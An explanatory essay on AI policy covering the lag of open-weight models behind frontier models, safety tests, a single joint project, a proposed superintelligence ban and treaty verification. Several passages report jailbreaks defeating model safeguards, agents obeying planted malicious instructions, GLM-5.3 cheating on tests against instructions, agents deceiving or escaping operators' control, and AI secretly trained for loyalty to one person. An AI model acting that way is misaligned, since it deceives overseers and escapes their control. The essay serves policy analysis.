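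Public benchmarks probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. A developer can train towards questions it has seen, deliberately or not. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, about an earlier Moonshot model, likewise judged that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use, and put it about six months behind.

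Open models can be only months behind the best models and still be much less capable. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a person. The study found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. If both trends continue, the difference in task length will keep growing even though the lag stays the same.

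### Falling costs

Followers can also offer a capability much more cheaply than the company that reached it first. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a hacking task that both models could reliably solve cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

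These are the costs of running a model. Training one costs far more, but that cost is falling too. If the cost of training a model with a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, which thousands of companies could afford. A group can also avoid most of the expense by modifying an open-weight model that somebody else trained.

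For now, most people can't run the strongest open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it. The model takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. Bergal's scenario, in which a very large number of people build dangerous AI, therefore doesn't describe 2026, though dozens of companies and governments could already run a model like Kimi K3, and anyone can rent chips.

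### What a three-month lead allows

Suppose a company finishes a model 93 days before the best open-weight developer will match it, and wants to use that time to find and repair the model's faults. A first assessment would take about 22 days, based on the time CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2 after its release. If repairs take six weeks, the length of Anthropic's postponement of its next training run, and retesting takes another 22 days, the work takes 86 days in all and leaves the company one week.

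If the second assessment finds another serious fault, the company can't repair it and test again before the open model catches up. A lead of six and a half months would leave time for two rounds of repairs and testing, and the ten years in Greenblatt's most favourable plan would leave time for 56 rounds.

Delaying only the release wouldn't slow the company's research, so it could do this with every model. If it stops development instead, it can use the 93 days only once, unless the followers also slow down. Some would, to the extent that they depend on copying the leader.

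Governments may also prefer to use a lead to stay ahead rather than to work on safety. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited Kimi K3 as a reason not to slow American developers with excessive regulation. But if a lead is considered too short to use for safety whenever rivals are close, it is hard to see when anyone would use it that way.

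### Why safeguards in a downloaded model don't bind its users

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests with separate filters, ban users and withdraw the model. Once people have the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can do none of these things. Before releasing the model, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can reverse much of that training by altering the weights. AISI points out that the loss of control is permanent, because nobody can recall every copy.

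Refusals in an open model are therefore more like a default setting that users can change. They still stop people who lack the skill or motive to remove them, and they matter when a business runs the model for its own customers. But the most dangerous users are also the most likely to remove them. Even a very careful developer can't control who modifies its model once the weights are published.

### What tests of these models found

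In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, celebrating American dominance. CAISI's parent department clearly welcomed the result, which is a reason to look for similar findings elsewhere.

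AISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely interfered with its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. However, CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

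Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable but not much better guarded. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, and never got past those of Claude models with their usual protections. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an outside company, Irregular, got a compatible result. In its tests, described in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 attempted all 13 simulated attacks without refusing and completed three of them at least once.

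GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory to get the right answers, even though Irregular had told it not to. This kind of cheating is much less distinctive, since American companies' models cheat on tests too. A developer's nationality also doesn't explain weak protection very well. In Gray Swan's December tests, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia was easier to hijack than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

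In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. The Straits Times adds that there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, as American companies' agents had. Chinese developers may have contained their agents better, had less capable agents, looked less hard for escapes or said less about what they found.

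### What Chinese developers and regulators require

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as riskier than its earlier models and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners had access during that time, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, a requirement that has no end date. Two weeks is long enough to find and fix some faults, but it gives everyone else very little time to prepare.

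Chinese law is stricter than American law in one respect. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this works much like a licence, and is closer to aircraft certification than any rule that binds American developers. A national standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

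But most of these checks concern what a chatbot tells the public, including political content, and they do little to assess whether a model could help attack a network or escape control. The 2023 rules also exempt research and services that aren't offered to the public in China, so they don't directly govern what a foreigner does with downloaded weights. China updated its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2025 to cover loss of control and the misuse of open models, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

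A government that can already block a chatbot's launch could also add tests for dangerous abilities, and could apply them before a company publishes a model's weights.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let a hospital or a government use AI without sending its data to another company. Users can adapt the model, and nobody else can change their copy or take it away. In June, the American government halted access to two of Anthropic's models, which it could not have done if customers had copies on their own computers. Open weights also limit how much power a few companies or governments can gain by controlling the best AI.

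Open-weight models also help safety research. AISI uses them in some of its work because certain experiments require access to a model's internals. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking permission or agreeing to redactions. Irregular could examine the publicly released version of GLM-5.3, while METR can study Anthropic's internal models only on terms that Anthropic accepts.

These benefits clearly outweigh the risks when a model gives criminals little new help, which is still true of most open models. The argument is much harder to make for a model that can attack networks by itself. Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, addressed the question in October after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the wave marked the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also saw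 the rush to repair systems as a sign that defences were working.

### Using the lead for defence

If followers will get a dangerous capability anyway, the leaders can use the time before then to make it less dangerous. Anthropic tried this by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners at first, and Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at producing working attacks, succeeding in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos.

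This is the best example so far of a careful leader protecting people from developers it can't control. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If defenders had fixed 95% of 10,000 flaws in those five months, and users had installed all those fixes, attackers with GLM-5.3 would still have had 500 to look for.

Security fixes can even help attackers temporarily. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The remedy is to deliver updates faster, which depends more on organisation than on having the best AI.

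Biological threats would be harder to defend against, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than three months. Nobody knows whether a safe superintelligence could defend people against a follower's uncontrolled one, or whether it could do so only by stopping everyone else from building theirs.

### Chips and distillation

Another approach is to slow the followers down with chip export controls, which limit the computing power that Chinese developers can buy. These controls work best if progress depends more on computing power than on software. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that progress still depends heavily on computing power. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model when it appeared. Mowshowitz thinks its size explains many of its gains and that Moonshot won't soon be able to make another such jump in size. He calls it suicidal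 to respond to better Chinese models by selling China more computing power.

American policy on this has been inconsistent. Semafor reports that the Trump administration worried about Chinese open-weight models while relaxing restrictions on some chips, a combination that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called "incoherent". Chip controls also don't affect weights that are already public, and they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. They may also make an agreement between the two governments harder to reach. Their value for safety depends on what the leading developers do with the extra months. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers with a bigger lead take more precautions, but real companies could use the time to build the next model sooner.

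Followers also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This saves a follower some of the work of discovering how to solve difficult problems. The new model may lack the original's caution, because the follower chooses which outputs to train on. Leaders can try to limit distillation by finding and banning customers who collect outputs on a large scale, and by hiding their own models' written reasoning.

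Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of it. Stopping distillation would therefore lengthen the lag but not make it permanent. Limits on distillation are also hard to enforce for a company that sells access to millions of people, because an honest customer's questions can look much like a competitor's. These limits seem worth having mainly because they do little harm to safety, but a long delay would also require tighter control of chips.

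### Sharing safety methods with rivals

Leaders could instead help the followers build safer models. A business that lets an agent use its computers doesn't want the agent to ignore instructions as GLM-5.3 did, so Z.ai has a commercial reason to adopt a cheap method that prevents this. The method protects people even if relations between the two countries are bad, and later developers can use it too.

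Some kinds of safety work are riskier to share than others. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may help a rival catch up. Detailed results of dangerous-capability tests can show others what to aim for. Methods for containing agents during training, and reports of how containment failed, are less risky to share, and they could have helped other developers avoid some of the mistakes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in July.

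Sharing does less to prevent misuse, because most protections against it depend on keeping control of the model. Leaving dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training data still gives some protection after users download the model. Disabling its refusals wouldn't supply the missing knowledge, so they would have to teach it to the model. This approach is less practical for hacking, since hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming, which is what most customers want the model for.

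## One joint project, or no builder at all

A developer with a three-month lead can't protect people from everyone behind it, so some people want to end the competition. Governments could merge the rival developers into one project or ban everyone from building superintelligence.

### One Western project

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines what would change if the West had one project instead of several. Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that merging them would be good, and tentatively guesses that it would do more harm than good.

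A single project would have no Western rival to beat, which should make it easier to spend time on safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race each other and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

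A joint project could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop just before the finish.

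The effect on information security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and it might have so many staff and buildings that thieves would have more ways in than before. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect a model's weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

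Forethought worries most about concentration of power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best models, but a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, leaving fewer independent institutions able to resist either of them. And if someone secretly trained the AI to be loyal to one person, few outsiders would have the expertise to discover it. Forethought fears that a small group could use such an AI to seize power permanently.

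A merger therefore reduces the pressure on the builder but makes the builder's character and competence matter more. If five developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking their method safe, merging them into one project could cut the chance of any such mistake from 41% to 10%. But if secrecy and political pressure raised the project's chance of error to 50%, the merger would make a mistake more likely, and there would be no better developer to turn to. A merger does nothing about bad aims, because the project's leaders would decide what the AI was for.

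Rules could limit what those leaders do. Forethought suggests limiting the project to training and testing basic models. The project would share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But Forethought doubts that such limits would hold once the project was very powerful, since a monopoly could abandon them without losing customers to a rival.

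The best argument against Forethought's conclusion comes from Forethought's own list of ways the conclusion could be wrong. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it much higher might reach a different conclusion. If a merger cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10%, it would add five percentage points of dictatorship risk. It would remove two points of takeover risk if that risk started at 8%, but ten if it started at 40%.

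Forethought also assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate a race between Western companies. That assumption looks weaker two years later, because Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI and the White House accord has no legal penalties. But a government that can't regulate several companies might not run a single project well either. Forethought similarly says that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government, and that the difference between a good version and a bad one matters more than the number of projects.

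### One international project

If China joined too, one project could also end the main international race. Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for such a project to the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI proposals to meet some of the same obstacles.

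Sharing control among governments would make it harder for one leader to seize the project, because that leader would have to fool the others or push them aside. But each member would learn how to build the AI and could leave with that knowledge. The project would then need a way to detect secret national projects, which is also the central problem for a halt to AI development.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

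Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The ban covers AI that surpasses people in most fields, or that could destroy humanity or take away human control, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included AI that only matched people.

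The pause covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department had its staff and rules in place, nobody could train or modify such a model, or deploy one that was not already in use. After that, companies would need the department's approval. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) adds that the department could inspect models and order companies to disconnect or disable them. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

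The ban also covers any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, mentions evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of weapons of mass destruction. Another trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

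Reason is a libertarian magazine and dislikes the whole bill, but this objection seems right. The pause appears to leave existing models in use, but the ban on precursors might not. A narrower definition could fix this, though the traits are useful warning signs because they appear before superintelligence does.

Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus does not support it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supported an AI agency and was open to a pause of some years, but objected to a permanent ban by one country alone.

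The bill directs the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. But until those measures worked, it would bind only developers within America's reach, and Chinese developers would need only months to catch up with the models American companies had stopped improving. Both versions are still in committee. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

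### A draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement meant to solve the problem of a one-country ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and well below what outside researchers think OpenAI used for the original GPT-4. Developers could do somewhat smaller training runs, but only under monitoring.

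The draft relies mainly on keeping track of chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check what it was being used for. Sixteen H100s do roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second during training, so they would need about five years to reach the forbidden level. A group with few enough chips to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow to matter, at least at first.

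The agreement would also restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build or violations harder to detect. MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

### When would it pay to stop?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that stopping AI development can be in a country's own interest. Critics of a moratorium usually say that a country would be foolish to stop because its rival would gain. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

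In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a pausing state's never does. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Three other quantities affect the result:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, W, which makes a rival's safe win worth 1 − W;
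- technological uncertainty, which makes the better-placed state less certain to win.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but the risk of catastrophe reduces its expected payoff to 0.33, so it does better to pause if its rival pauses. If its rival races, the expected payoff is −0.03 for racing and −0.19 for pausing, so the state should race too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

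Their formulas give the following values of C at which the outcome changes.

| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states; racing alone wins 82% of the time | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9: each does what it expects the other to do | Above 8.9 |
| Equal states; racing alone wins 68% of the time | Below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2: each does what it expects the other to do | Above 2.2 |
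| As in the top row, but a rival's safe win is worth 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9: each does what it expects the other to do | Above 5.9 |
| One state wins 88% of the time if both act alike | Below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | Above 3.6 |

Few people would say human extinction is only nine times as bad as winning is good, so a government that believed the 15% figure would have good reason to pause in every row. But that figure is only loosely based on evidence. Roussel and colleagues chose it in light of surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those surveys did not cover how much of the risk comes from racing. The 1.6 in the top row would rise to 2.9 if the risk were 5% and fall to 0.6 if the risk were 30%.

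The model's "pause" is also much milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and it is always safe. In a lasting halt, nobody gets the prize, and a state that broke the halt would have no competitor. On the same figures, that state could expect 0.85 − 0.15C from building alone. It should therefore keep to the halt if C is above 2.3 and it values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, or if C is above 5.7 and it values such a world at zero. The case for stopping still holds for a lasting halt, but only if governments fear a catastrophe more or are fairly content with the world as it is.

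Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do fear one. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence is dated, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and The Standard reports that another executive order has ruled out requiring licences for new models before their release.

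### Would China stop?

According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". In the model's terms, he thinks that the winner takes everything and that losing control of AI is a small danger by comparison, and a state with those beliefs races no matter what its rival does.

The follower has more reason than the leader to break an agreement. In the bottom row of the table, it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, so it is reasonable to suspect a country that is behind. But Bessent's conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that China won't pause alone. The leader in that row should pause once C is above 1.4, even if its rival races, because it would still win 62% of the time and its AI would be safe. Bessent's conclusion is much stronger if the two countries are nearly level.

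Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea. Technology companies that benefit from the idea do much of the lobbying for it. But the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's plan to pursue superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. A company's plan doesn't prove what its government intends, though people say America is racing in large part because of American companies' plans.

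Even if China isn't racing, it might not agree to stop. Its government could want to catch up first, or suspect that America was proposing a halt to preserve its lead. But Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

They add that a race could start a war even if neither side lost control of its AI. Governments can count missiles but can't easily measure AI capability, so each side might think it was stronger, or fear that the other soon would be. The two countries might also let AI make more military decisions to react faster. Rendall and colleagues think a deliberate attack on the other side's data centres is less likely, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

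These arguments make a good case that racing is bad for both countries, though the two papers are not independent, since Leonard Dung co-wrote both. The arguments don't show that either country would trust the other to stop, and a promise to stop if the other side does gives little assurance until each can check whether the other has stopped.

### What inspectors would have to find

A large training run in a known data centre would be the easiest violation to detect, but a secret data centre would be harder to find. Reaching 10²⁵ calculations in three months takes about 3,200 H100s. These use around 4.5 megawatts, compared with hundreds for the largest AI data centres, so inspectors who looked only for unusual power use could easily miss them. MIRI's draft therefore calls for tracking chips from the factory, where there are few makers to watch. Chips that companies bought before an agreement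 would be harder to trace.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A developer could claim to be using a data centre to answer customers' questions while training a new model there, or it could divide the training among many small sites. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to detect, because much of the work consists of running the model, as serving customers does. Inspectors might therefore need access to the software and records in each facility. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would accept so much monitoring, and a country might reasonably fear that inspectors would steal its secrets.

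Research is the hardest to verify because a better training method can fit in a notebook. An agreement could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview scientists, but a determined government could probably still hide a small research team.

How quickly inspectors discover a secret project matters as much as whether they do. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, they have a 72% chance of finding it if it takes a year, but only a 27% chance if it takes three months. The other country must also have time to respond, for example by resuming its own work or cutting off the supply of chips.

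A halt that mostly works could make the builder's character matter more than it does now. Law-abiding developers would stop, so any superintelligence would come from somebody willing to break the law and work in secret, without outside evaluators. That would be a poor result if a careful developer could have solved alignment fairly easily. But if no developer can build superintelligence safely, a halt that greatly delays it is still worth having.

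### When computing gets cheaper

Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A fixed limit on computing power would then stop working.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today, and the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. Developers could train it within the American bill's limit of 10²⁵ after about four years, and within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ after a little over six. In less than eight years, a group with 16 H100s could train it in a year without using a monitored facility, and newer chips would make this possible sooner.

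Both proposals allow officials to change the limits. But to keep forbidding the same model, they would have to cut the limits by two-thirds every year. After eight years, the American limit would be about 1.5 × 10²¹ calculations, which 16 H100s can do in under three days. By then, inspectors who had started with a few dozen companies would have to watch universities and small businesses all over the world.

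Slowing the research itself would help more. If restrictions reduced the yearly fall from two-thirds to one-third, the group with 16 H100s would need 21 years instead of eight. But the restrictions would cover ideas and publications as well as machines, and would be hard to write without stopping some safety research. They would also have to cover AI models already in use, because those can now do part of the research.

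How much time a halt must provide depends on how hard alignment is. Eight years would be nearly enough for Greenblatt's most favourable plan, which assumes about ten, but not if the work takes several generations, as MIRI thinks it could.
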